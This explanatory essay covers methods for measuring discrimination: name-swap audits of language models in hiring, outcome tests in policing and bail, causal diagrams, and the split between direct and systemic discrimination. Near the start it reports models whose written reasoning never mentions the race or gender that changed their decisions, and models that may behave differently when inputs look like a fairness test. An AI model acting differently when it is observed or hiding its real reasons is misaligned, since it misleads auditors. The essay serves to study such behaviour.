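Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the signaled race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

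A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names, the models always ranked the four equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked profiles equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers got more informative rankings by varying the quality of the profiles as well as the names. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference they measured.

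Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions as well as the names, so a female version might describe an "understanding" professional and a male version a "technical" one. In a smaller test with 300 résumés, they kept the descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Male versions then received higher salary estimates from three of four models when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one when it acted as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. Only that part is direct discrimination as defined here, because the rest came from different wording in the record.

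The type of software also matters. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. According to Keita and colleagues, these were embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that a program can find the résumés closest to a job description. They may not have had the training that seems to have changed the behaviour of chatbots. The percentages measure how often one group came out ahead, but not the size of its lead.

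Averages for single groups can hide effects on people who belong to two groups. *AI in hiring* (An and co-authors, VoxDev) describes an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Chance differences can also be mistaken for bias. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of AI agents, only 4 of 34 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper warns against comparing the spread across several groups with the random difference between two, because the gap between the highest and lowest of four averages tends to be larger by chance alone.

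Even a name-swap test can mislead if the applications paired with each name differ. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under new instructions, but the sample happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

### Inferring discrimination from past decisions

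This problem is larger with past decisions, because nobody assigned the groups at random. Analysts often use *regression* to estimate the gap between groups among people who are alike on other recorded facts, called controls. If the decision-maker relied on something the analyst cannot see, the analyst may find discrimination that did not happen or miss discrimination that did.

Adding controls can also hide discrimination. Suppose an employer has 100 equally able people from each of two groups, and promotes 50 from group A to a senior grade but only 30 from group B. Senior staff earn £60,000 and junior staff £40,000, so average pay is £50,000 in A and £46,000 in B. A regression that controls for grade finds no gap in pay, because everyone in the same grade earns the same. This result is correct about the pay scale, but it misses the discrimination in promotions that caused the gap in average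 pay.

An *outcome test* instead uses what happened after the decision. If officers find contraband less often when they search members of one group, they may have searched that group on weaker suspicion. But the test uses the average for everyone searched, while how much suspicion officers require shows only in *marginal cases*, the people they only just decided to search.

The earlier example of police searches shows how this can mislead. The probabilities of carrying contraband are again spread evenly within each group, and the table compares group A with three versions of group B:

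| Group | Range of probabilities | Bar for a search | Share searched | Searches that find contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–40% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B: same risk, lower bar | 0–40% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| B: higher risk, same bar | 0–60% | 20% | 67% | 40% |
| B: higher risk, lower bar | 0–60% | 10% | 83% | 35% |

The outcome test gives the correct result when the groups have the same risk. When B has a higher risk and officers apply the same bar to both groups, the test wrongly indicates discrimination against A. In the last row, officers discriminate against B, but the test again indicates discrimination against A. A *benchmark test*, which compares the share of each group that is searched, correctly indicates discrimination against B in the last row but wrongly indicates it in the row above.

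Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the two tests. They infer discrimination against a group only when officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. In the table, only the version of B with the same risk and a lower bar meets both conditions. The combined test is inconclusive for the other two versions, so it avoids the false alarm but also misses the discrimination in the last row.

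The method assumes that as the probability of carrying contraband rises, the ratio of one group's members to the other's at that probability moves in only one direction. Suppose officers search members of B more often than members of A but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Officers must then be applying a lower threshold of probability when deciding to search B, whichever group is riskier. If B is riskier, an equal or higher threshold would have made searches of B at least as successful as searches of A. If B is less risky, an equal or higher threshold would have led to no more searches of B than of A. The assumption can fail if one group has more people at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread racial discrimination.

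Another approach is to look for the marginal cases themselves. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) studied courts that assigned defendants to bail judges almost at random. Some defendants went free only because they got a lenient judge, and comparing judges made it possible to estimate how often such defendants reoffended. This requires assumptions about how judges differ, for example that a stricter judge would not release people whom a more lenient one would detain. Like all outcome tests, it also requires accurate outcome data.

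Even an outcome test that isolates marginal cases may disagree with an audit, because it checks whether both groups face the same threshold for the expected outcome. In the lower-mean example with random error, a score of 1 predicts a potential of 0.8 in group A but 0.7 in group B. If the college admits everyone with an expected potential of at least 0.8, members of A need a score of 1 and members of B need 1.125. An audit with two applicants who both scored 1.1 would find direct discrimination, since only the one from A would get in. An outcome test would find none, because marginal applicants from both groups have the same expected potential.

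Comparing error rates can also miss discrimination when the answer treated as correct is a past decision. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) point out in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* that a model can pass this comparison while learning from unfair decisions. They try to estimate the decision each person deserved, assuming that it does not depend on group after accounting for the other recorded facts.

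Their method also needs a fact about applicants that helps predict who deserves approval but does not affect how unfairly the decision-maker treats them. Suppose that in a disadvantaged group, a bank approves 30% of applicants with steady jobs and 15% of those without, while in an advantaged group it approves 68% and 44%. The method assumes that the bank never approves undeserving members of the disadvantaged group and never refuses deserving members of the advantaged group. The approval rates in the disadvantaged group then imply that people with steady jobs are twice as likely to deserve a loan as people without. The refusal rates in the advantaged group, 32% and 56%, imply that the shares of people with and without steady jobs who do not deserve a loan are in the ratio 4 to 7. Both conditions hold only if 60% of people with steady jobs and 30% of those without deserve loans. The bank must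 therefore be refusing half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants and approving a fifth of the undeserving advantaged ones.

The calculation works only if unfairness runs in the assumed direction, which would be a poor assumption for the language models that favoured Black candidates. The method also assumes that the other recorded facts are accurate, so if a test underrates one group, the method would count the effects as deserved.

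### Two explanations for the same data

Some questions about discrimination have no answer in the data at all. Hardt and colleagues' two lending situations have the same joint distribution of group, score and repayment, although one score adds points for group membership and the other simply measures wealth. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, separate such cases with causal diagrams. In the first situation, group affects the score in two ways:

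group → repayment → financial activity → score

group → score

In the second, it does so in only one:

group → wealth → score

The analyst chooses *resolving variables*, which are facts that a decision may legitimately use even though group membership affects them. A score shows *unresolved discrimination* if any chain of arrows from group to score avoids all of these variables. Suppose the analyst accepts both financial activity and wealth as resolving variables. The first score shows unresolved discrimination because an arrow runs directly from group to score. The second doesn't, because its only chain from group to score passes through wealth.

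The answer depends on the diagram and on the judgement that wealth is acceptable, and the data cannot settle either. More than one diagram may fit the same data, and leaving out an arrow is a strong claim about the world. If the analyst rejects wealth because past discrimination kept one group poor, both scores show unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after the analyst has chosen the resolving variables, no test based only on the joint distribution can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

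### Rules that never see the group

A program that does not use a field for race will pass any test that changes only that field. It may still treat people differently because of race if it uses a close substitute, such as a name or postcode. In Hardt and colleagues' first lending situation, the substitute could be the language an applicant speaks at home. Once the lender knows the applicant's group, the language does not help predict repayment, so its only use is to reveal the group.

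Kilbertus and colleagues define *proxy discrimination* in terms of proxies for a protected attribute, such as a name or address that can indicate race. A rule discriminates through a proxy if setting that proxy to a different value changes the distribution of decisions. An experimenter can change a name or an address much more easily than a person's race, but must first decide which proxies are objectionable. For example, a postcode could reveal an applicant's race and also matter for a job that requires living nearby.

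Removing names from résumés does not remove every clue to a candidate's demographic group. Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates affiliated with the historically Black colleges. A college signals more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern inside the models that separate data had linked to race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine openly available models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity.

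In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate the legitimate and illegitimate routes by which gender or race affects a résumé's score. They generated 60,884 résumés whose characteristics follow American population statistics, and had mostly small or older models score them. They divided the effect of gender or race into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through name and address, and a remaining direct part. In 6 of 120 cases, the direct and indirect parts cancelled out, so a comparison of overall scores would have missed both.

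They also report direct discrimination in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's group, but the word "direct" is doubtful. The researchers built the résumés so that a model could learn about gender or race only through other facts, such as the name, and any effect through the name should count as indirect. But they grouped rare categories together for the calculation. If a group included both more and less feminine names, the difference between them could appear as a direct effect. The models may well have discriminated, but the method may have counted some indirect discrimination as direct.

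### Can an experiment change race alone?

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea that audits measure a direct effect of race. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) explains the argument. If social practices and institutions make race what it is, then researchers cannot change race alone while keeping schooling, income and work history the same. A Greg and a Jamal with identical résumés differ in more than race, because race affected what each had to do to get that résumé. Researchers rely on the social meaning of race when they choose names. They compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because of what the first two names convey about race.

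An audit changes only a signal of race, such as a name, so researchers can measure how employers respond to it without separating race from the rest of a person's life. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as manipulating employers' perceptions of race. The social meaning of a name doesn't prevent this measurement, since it helps explain why employers respond to the name.

Under this reply, the experiment is still valid but supports a narrower conclusion. Names can also suggest social class, and readers do not always infer the intended race. Braun and colleagues cite survey evidence that people recognised Black first names as Black 75% of the time on average, and 82.5% when a Black surname followed. An audit therefore measures the response to a particular name, which may be weaker than the response to a person whose race is obvious.

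Kohler-Hausmann's point about identical résumés also still applies. In the under-recording case, an audit would correctly find no direct discrimination, even though a real applicant from B has more potential than one from A with the same score.

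## How much of a disparity comes from each source, and from what starting point is it counted?

Three sound studies of one decision can reach different verdicts on discrimination if each holds something different equal. Bohren and colleagues show this by having three imaginary economists study the clinic in their cancer-screening example, where a physician relies on a nurse's notes:

- Same file: one economist gives the physician identical files for Black and white patients, and reports discrimination against white patients.
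- Same history: another has patients tell the nurse the same things but lets the nurse write the file, and reports slight discrimination against Black patients.
- Same cancer status: a third tests patients for cancer after the physician has decided, compares those with the same result, and reports much greater discrimination against Black patients.

All three results are correct. The economists differ in their *reference qualification*, the attribute on which they hold people equal before comparing decisions.

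### Splitting a disparity into parts

A job application depends on earlier decisions by teachers, referees and past employers. In a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bohren and colleagues use the term *systemic discrimination* for the effect of discrimination in other decisions on the decision being studied.

Let A(g, s) be the decision that a person from group g gets with record s. Let μ(y, g) be the average decision for people from group g whose reference qualification is y. For two groups, w and b, the definitions are:

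- Direct discrimination: A(w, s) ≠ A(b, s) for some record s.
- Total discrimination: T(y) = μ(y, w) − μ(y, b).
- Systemic discrimination: S(y) = μ(y, w) − μ̃(y, b).

Here μ̃(y, b) is the average decision that people from b would get if the decision-maker applied w's rule to them. With the same rule for both groups, only differences in their records can produce a gap. The rest of the total is the average direct discrimination against people from b, D(y) = μ̃(y, b) − μ(y, b). Therefore:

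T(y) = D(y) + S(y)

Suppose the nurse gives each patient a risk score, and that patients who tell the nurse the same things get these scores:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Black patients | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A physician recommends screening for white patients with a medium or high score, but only for Black patients with a high score. As a result, 80% of white patients and 30% of Black patients get the recommendation, so total discrimination is 50 percentage points. If the rule for white patients applied to everyone, 60% of Black patients would get it. Systemic discrimination is the 20-point gap between 80% and 60%, and direct discrimination is the 30-point gap between 60% and 30%.

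The split changes if we apply the rule for Black patients to everyone instead. White patients would then get the recommendation 40% of the time, which makes systemic discrimination 10 points and direct discrimination 40. The data provide no basis for preferring either calculation. Bohren and colleagues also give a version that averages the two results. Here it gives 15 points for systemic discrimination and 35 for direct.

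Bias in a record has no effect on a decision if the decision rule treats the biased and correct values the same. If the nurse only lowered some Black patients' scores from high to medium, and the physician recommended screening for everyone with either score, there would be no systemic discrimination.

The parts can also have opposite signs. For example, teachers might take half a point off the marks of every member of group B, and a college might lower B's cutoff by half a point to compensate. Direct discrimination in favour of B then cancels systemic discrimination against it, and the total is zero. An audit of the college alone would find only the discrimination in favour of B.

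### Choosing how far back to start

The reference qualification determines how much earlier discrimination the total includes. Researchers who hold the whole record equal leave out everything that happened before the decision, so their total contains only direct discrimination. According to Bohren and colleagues, most economic studies of discrimination make this choice implicitly. Researchers who hold nothing equal count the entire gap between the groups, and so assume that the groups would not differ without discrimination. Researchers who hold equal the present value of the construct, such as cancer status or ability to do a job, count bias in the record but not the history that shaped the construct.

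This helps explain a common dispute about statistical controls. Chicago Booth describes two studies that controlled for applicants' credit scores and leverage. The journalist Michael Hobbes mocked this approach, tweeting that racism disappears once you remove the influence of all the other racist systems. Even if such a study correctly finds no direct discrimination, a study that compares applicants who are equally able to repay may still find a gap between groups. The difference between the two results measures systemic discrimination.

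### Distorted records and changed attributes

Earlier discrimination can distort the record of an attribute or change the attribute itself. Bohren and colleagues call these effects *informational* and *technological* systemic discrimination. If y* is the present value of the construct, they divide the distribution of records like this:

p(s | y, g) = ∫ p(s | y*, y, g) · p(y* | y, g) dy*

Informational discrimination is a difference between groups in p(s | y*, y, g), so equally able people have different records. Technological discrimination is a difference between groups in p(y* | y, g), so people who started out equal are no longer equally able.

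Only informational discrimination is a fault of measurement. If biased teachers mark group B half a point too low, a better test would correct the error. But if poor schooling lowers group B's potential by half a point, even a perfect test would show the loss, and checking the test would reveal no fault.

Informational discrimination can make one group's scores less precise without lowering them, as when a test designed to screen men measures women's productivity less precisely. A decision-maker who knows that one group's scores are half a point too low can add the half point back. That doesn't work for imprecise scores, because nobody knows which ones are too high and which are too low. The decision-maker has to collect better information about the group with less precise scores or ignore some of what is known about the other group.

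Technological discrimination can even come from decisions that people expect but nobody has made yet. In a laboratory experiment in the 2023 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues had two companies pay participants for their effort, and one company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less hard, so the other company also paid that group less, even though it treated everyone alike. The process may also work in reverse. Bohren and colleagues cite research by De Sousa and Niederle on a French rule requiring chess teams to include a minimum number of women. After the rule took effect, female players in France improved and those elsewhere did not, presumably because the quota gave clubs a reason to train women.

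### The iterated audit

An ordinary audit measures direct discrimination in one decision. To measure systemic discrimination, a researcher also needs to know how earlier decisions affect later ones. Bohren and colleagues call their method for doing this an *iterated audit*.

Suppose people apply for internships and then for entry-level jobs. A researcher audits both decisions and also measures how much an internship improves an applicant's chances of getting a job, because adding up the gaps from the two audits would not give the total disparity. A small gap in internships could do great harm if employers rarely hire anyone without one. A large gap might do no harm if employers know about it and give internships less weight when they assess applicants from the group that has trouble getting them.

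When the earlier decision has only a few possible results, the researcher can estimate the effect of each and combine the estimates. Bohren and colleagues call this the constructive approach. It is impractical for results such as reference letters, which can vary in too many ways. In their experimental approach, the researcher creates realistic sets of letters for each group and shows them to employers under different names. This measures the overall effect of the letters but does not show which differences between them caused it.

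### From first jobs to later ones

Bohren and colleagues report two field experiments in their manuscript of October 2024. For the constructive one, they sent fictitious applications to the car firms that had shown the largest racial gap in Kline and colleagues' audit. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had one previous job in the same sector and area. The firms called them back at these rates:

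| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

After an adjustment for differences between cities, the gap in callback rates between white and Black applicants without experience was 13 percentage points. Experience raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black applicants but only about 5 for white applicants, so firms discriminated most against applicants who needed a first job. The narrowing of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. With about 1,000 observations, the researchers estimated the narrowing at 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.4, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

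To estimate how many applicants would gain experience, the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers and counted the vacancies in each area. The managers said that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, compared with 71% for experienced ones. The median number of vacancies was eight, and at that number the researchers attribute nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring to systemic discrimination.

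A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose everyone starts by applying for eight jobs and employers decide independently. About 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants then get a first job. When they next apply, the chance of an offer from any one employer is 19.7% for white applicants and 12.7% for Black applicants, a gap of 7 points. If Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants, the gap would still be 4 points because of how employers treat them, so 3 points, or 43%, are systemic. If white applicants instead had only as much experience as Black applicants, their chance would fall by 2 points, so only 28% of the gap would count as systemic. The manuscript's "half" is best read as a rough estimate, because it depends on which group's experience is changed in the calculation, as well as on the survey and the number of jobs.

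The number of vacancies affects systemic discrimination because it affects who gets experience. Systemic discrimination is greatest when there are enough vacancies that white applicants usually find a first job, but few enough that Black applicants often don't. It is smaller when there are only one or two vacancies, because few people of either race find a first job, and when there are a great many, because nearly everyone does.

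### Letters of recommendation

The other field experiment tested whether the wording of reference letters disadvantages women. Real letters describe people with different qualifications, so the researchers had a language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. Earlier research had found that such models reproduce the differences in human letters. For example, one letter called a man "self-driven", while another called a woman "diligent".

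They then recruited 296 managers with experience of hiring for jobs in science and technology. Each rated four applicants on how likely they were to recommend them for the next stage and what hourly wage they would expect to pay. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used the ratings to match them with real job-seekers. The applications came in three sets:

- a male name with a letter written for a man
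- a female name with a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed
- a female name with a letter written for a woman

The managers assigned a 21% higher wage to men with men's letters than to women with women's letters. When women had men's letters, the gaps in wages and hiring ratings were statistically insignificant. The table gives the gaps as percentages of a standard deviation, with positive figures favouring men. The direct part is the total minus the systemic part.

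| | Hiring rating | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total discrimination | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Systemic, from the letters | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| Direct, from the name | 2.0 | −11.3 |

An ordinary audit, which changes only the name, would have found almost no difference in treatment. This may help explain why recent hiring audits find little direct discrimination against women on average, even though gaps in pay and employment remain.

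It is unclear what the managers were responding to. The researchers controlled for how strongly each letter stressed ability, leadership, independence and standing out from others, but this hardly reduced the gap. The experiment shows what such wording can do to an applicant, but a language model wrote the letters, so the size of the effect could differ with letters from human referees.

### Does it help to tell evaluators about the bias?

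The 2023 version of the paper contains two tests of whether decision-makers correct for biased records once they know about the bias. In one, hiring managers rated résumés whose work experience reflected the racial gap that the sociologist Devah Pager had found in an earlier audit. *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), a registry entry for the trial, gives the sample as 208 managers who each rated four résumés.

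The researchers told the managers about Pager's findings and how the differences in experience had arisen. When applicants had the experience typical of their racial group, the managers still rated Black applicants about 20% of a standard deviation below white applicants. Almost all of this gap came from the difference in experience. The information did not remove the gap, but there seems to have been no comparison group of managers who weren't told, so we can't tell how much it helped.

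The other test did compare informed and uninformed people. The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups and had them complete tasks. "Recommenders" then estimated how many tasks each participant had completed, using a signal that was too high for one group and too low for the other. "Evaluators" saw only the recommenders' estimates and then made their own. Everyone knew that the signal was biased and that the groups were random. In one condition they couldn't see which group a participant belonged to, so they couldn't correct the estimates. In the other they could see it, and accurate estimates earned them money.

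Recommenders who could see the group corrected only part of the bias, and evaluators made no statistically significant correction. Bohren and colleagues suggest that recommenders gave people too much credit for results that came from the biased signal, and that evaluators assumed the recommenders had already corrected it. Information about the bias therefore did little, even though the bias was simple and the evaluators had good reason to correct it. Real decision-makers seldom know the size of the bias so exactly, though they may have more practice and more at stake.

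### Measuring disparity when outcomes are missing

Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot observe the reference qualification for everyone. In bail decisions, a natural choice is whether a defendant released before trial would commit misconduct, such as missing a hearing or committing another crime. Courts learn this only about the people they release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, still found a way to measure the disparity among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

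An invented example with 100 defendants from each of two groups shows how little information is missing:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 84 | 68 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 12 | 20 |
| Released and did not | 72 | 48 |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were released | 20 | 40 |

The court's records contain everything except the last row. Once researchers estimate that row, they can calculate the figures that follow. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the court released 72 of 80 in A (90%) and 48 of 60 in B (80%). Among those who would, it released 60% in A and 50% in B. The gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct is therefore 10 points in both cases. The other 6 points of the 16-point gap in overall release rates come from the difference in risk between the groups.

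Arnold and colleagues estimate the missing row by comparing judges in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in each group would equal that group's average risk. No judge does, but some come close, so the researchers extrapolate from the pattern across judges. For example, suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of group B see misconduct from 30%, 33% and 37% of the people they release. The trend suggests a rate of about 40% for a judge who released everyone.

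Arnold and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained after they accounted for the difference in risk. They stress that their measure, unlike an audit, includes discrimination through seemingly neutral characteristics as well as race itself. A judge who relied on a biased criminal record would therefore add to the gap even without considering race.

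The result depends heavily on the estimate of average risk. If the true figure for B in the example were 30 instead of 40, the court would have released only 69% of B's harmless defendants, and the gap among harmless defendants would be 21 points. Unequal policing could also make the method overstate one group's risk and understate the discrimination against that group.

Algorithms pose a further difficulty because a judge may have detained someone whom the algorithm would release, so researchers cannot observe whether that person was qualified for release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that researchers then need four quantities, two for each racial group: the average qualification and how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow actual qualifications.

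### Equal in what respect?

The two-thirds figure for New York counts only disparities among defendants with the same risk. If discrimination in schools or hiring had raised one group's risk, researchers counting from an earlier starting point would attribute some of the remaining third to discrimination as well. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination broadly as different treatment of "ostensibly 'equal'" people, and notes that researchers often need to specify in what ways people must be equal to deserve equal treatment. Researchers can use data to measure the gap from any starting point, but not to determine which starting point matters morally.

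One view is that decisions should depend on people's present attributes. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) calls this *formal equality of opportunity*. Anyone may apply for a position, and the decision-maker assesses applicants only on what is relevant to it. On this view, a biased test wrongs people because it underestimates their ability, but an accurate test does not wrong them, even if it reveals a difference that began in childhood. The view is most appealing when other people depend on the decision, as patients depend on a surgeon's present skill, however the surgeon acquired it.

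In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer starts instead from what people can control. He separates the causes of success into effort and circumstances, such as a person's family or school, and argues that disadvantages from circumstances should not count against anyone. Because circumstances also affect how hard people try, he does not compare effort directly. He groups people with the same circumstances, ranks them within each group, and treats people of the same rank in different groups as having made equal efforts.

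Suppose poor schooling has lowered the potential of everyone in group B by half a point. An applicant from B whose potential is now 0.7 and an applicant from A whose potential is 1.2 each rank above 88% of their own group. Roemer's method treats them as equals, so a college that admits people from A above 1 would admit people from B above 0.5. It would admit 15.9% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The main difficulty is the method's assumption that any difference between the groups as a whole comes from circumstances and not from choices their members are responsible for.

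### When is demographic parity justified?

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines when considerations like these justify demographic parity. It adds to Friedler and colleagues' three spaces a *potential space*, which represents the abilities that people could develop from birth. It uses the term *life's bias* for whatever makes groups with equal potential develop different abilities.

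Hertweck and colleagues use an example from Binns in which women have worse records of repaying loans than men. The cause might be measurement bias, if lenders let men pay late without recording it, or life's bias, if women find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. Hertweck and colleagues reason that people are no more responsible for the circumstances of their upbringing than for a lender's faulty records. If this lack of responsibility is why measurement bias is unfair, a decision-maker who should correct for measurement bias should also correct for life's bias.

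Someone who thinks decisions should reward merit can object to this step. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that merit, in the usual sense, depends on what people do. If two people contribute equally but a faulty record hides one person's contribution, that person deserves better. If circumstances prevented one of them from contributing as much, the merit argument gives no reason to treat the two alike. The disagreement is therefore about whether measurement bias is wrong because people cannot control it or because it hides what they have achieved.

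Hertweck and colleagues also accept that some of life's bias may be just. On one view they discuss, parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and improves the children's test scores. *Luck egalitarians*, who object to inequalities that people did not choose, would disagree, and they regard unequal talent as undeserved too. The philosopher John Rawls, however, would allow some inequalities from natural talent, provided that social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible.

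Choices are also hard to classify. If members of one group more often pick jobs with flexible hours, this may reflect free choice or their upbringing. Bohren and colleagues let the researcher decide whether to count such differences as discrimination.

These arguments lead to the rule that demographic parity is justified if and only if groups have equal innate potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues reject this as a general rule because they find counterexamples. They conclude that knowing the cause of a gap is not enough to settle whether to equalise decisions.

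Weerts and colleagues give an example in which parity harms the disadvantaged group, similar in structure to one from Hertweck and colleagues. Two groups have the same innate risk of a deadly disease, but one lives in areas without affordable, nutritious food and becomes ill more often. Preventive treatment works but has severe side effects. Suppose 30 in every 100 people in the poorer group will develop the disease, compared with 10 in the other group, and doctors can identify them perfectly. Treating both groups at the same rate, say 20 in 100, would leave untreated 10 people in the poorer group who will develop the disease, and give 10 healthy people in the other group a harmful treatment. Equal treatment rates would therefore make the unjust gap in illness worse.

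Parity is easier to defend when a favourable decision benefits everyone who receives it, as an interview benefits a suitable applicant. A loan helps people who can repay it but harms those who can't, whatever made repayment difficult. Weerts and colleagues suggest that equalised odds may sometimes suit such cases better, because it compares people with the same actual outcome. However, it doesn't guarantee equal benefit either.

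### A skill lost to poor schooling

Consider an applicant from group B who was born with a potential of 1.2 and lost half a point because of poor schooling. The test accurately gives a score of 0.7, and the college, which admits everyone above 1, rejects the applicant. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on what we hold equal:

| What is held equal | Comparable applicant from A | Is there total discrimination? |
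|---|---|---|
| Test score | Scores 0.7, rejected | No |
| Potential when applying | Has 0.7, rejected | No |
| Potential at birth | Born with 1.2, admitted | Yes, if discrimination caused the poor schooling |

Someone who thinks that decisions should depend on present attributes would say that the college has made no mistake, though the applicant may have a complaint against the schools. Bohren and colleagues' framework classifies the loss as technological systemic discrimination if the researcher starts from potential at birth and includes the decisions that gave group B worse schools. For Roemer, the loss should not count against the applicant, because children don't choose their schools. Hertweck and colleagues would call the loss life's bias, and would consider it unjust if the difference between the schools was unjust.

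These classifications can differ if nobody discriminated. Suppose group B has worse schools only because more of its members live in remote places where teachers are hard to recruit. Roemer would still treat the schooling as a circumstance outside the applicant's control. But no earlier decision-maker treated the groups differently, so the loss would not be systemic discrimination in Bohren and colleagues' sense.

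People who agree that the college should make up for poor schooling may still doubt that an equal admission rate would do so. Weerts and colleagues argue that a correction made only when people apply for a job will do little for real equality, because the disadvantage has built up over years and may continue after the decision. Someone who gets an interview may still face unfair treatment later in the selection process.

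Lowering the cutoff for a disadvantaged group may also mostly benefit members who were not held back. Suppose both groups have the same potential at birth, but half of group B attended good schools and lost nothing, while the other half attended poor schools and lost one point. With a single cutoff of 1, the college admits 15.9% of those from good schools and 2.3% of those from poor schools. To admit 15.9% of group B overall, it has to lower the group's cutoff to about 0.63. It then admits 27% of the group's members from good schools, but only 5% of those from poor schools.

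## Which remedies fit which source?

A college that finds unequal admission rates can change its decision rule or correct its record. In all three admissions cases, it admits 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B, but the right remedy differs. The college can change the rule by applying a cutoff of 1 to everybody, which removes group membership from the rule. Or it can correct the record by keeping the current cutoffs and adding 0.5 to the score of every member of B. The table shows the college's mistakes among 10,000 applicants from B, counting anyone with a potential above 1 as suitable.

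| Remedy | Under-recording | Higher cutoff | Lower mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 919 wrongly rejected | 919 wrongly rejected | No mistakes |
| One cutoff for everyone | 919 wrongly rejected | No mistakes | No mistakes |
| Add 0.5 to B's scores | No mistakes | No mistakes | 919 wrongly admitted |
| Both | No mistakes | 1,498 wrongly admitted | 919 wrongly admitted |

Using a single cutoff fixes the case where B faced a higher one. It doesn't help when the test under-records B's potential, because the college already uses a single cutoff in that case. Adding half a point to B's scores fixes the under-recording. If B's mean potential is lower, adding half a point equalizes admission rates only by admitting members of B whose potential is above 0.5, while members of A still need 1. A college might choose to do that to make up for poor schooling, but it would not be correcting an error in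 the test.

The half point also happens to cancel the higher cutoff, but this repair fails if someone later abolishes the higher cutoff without removing the half point. The college will then admit 3,085 members of B, nearly half of them unsuitable.

After adding half a point, the college admits 1,587 people from each group in all three cases, so it could not detect the mistake in the lower-mean case from equal admission rates. It could find a higher cutoff in its own files, but it could not use them to distinguish under-recording from a lower mean. The college therefore needs information from outside the record before it can safely correct the record.

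### Replacing a label or dropping a feature

The most direct remedy for a biased label is a better label, as when the maker of the hospital software added health to a label based on cost. If a better label is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel suggest in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that researchers collect it for a sample. Even a sample too small to train a model on may show which features help predict the true outcome.

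Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the view that useless ones do no harm. With a biased label, a feature can improve predictions of the label and make predictions of the construct worse. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make one arrest for every two offences in one person's neighbourhood and one for every four in the other's. The person in the heavily policed area has therefore committed about four offences, and the other about eight. Suppose also that each person's next total will fall halfway between their last one and an average of six:

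| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed area | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1.75 |

A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area. A court that treats this prediction as a risk of offending will then rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only past arrests would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

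Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for dropping a feature. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the doubtful feature and X all the other features. If the model's predictions rise or fall in a straight line with Z, dropping Z cannot increase the average squared error in predicting Y when:

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X)

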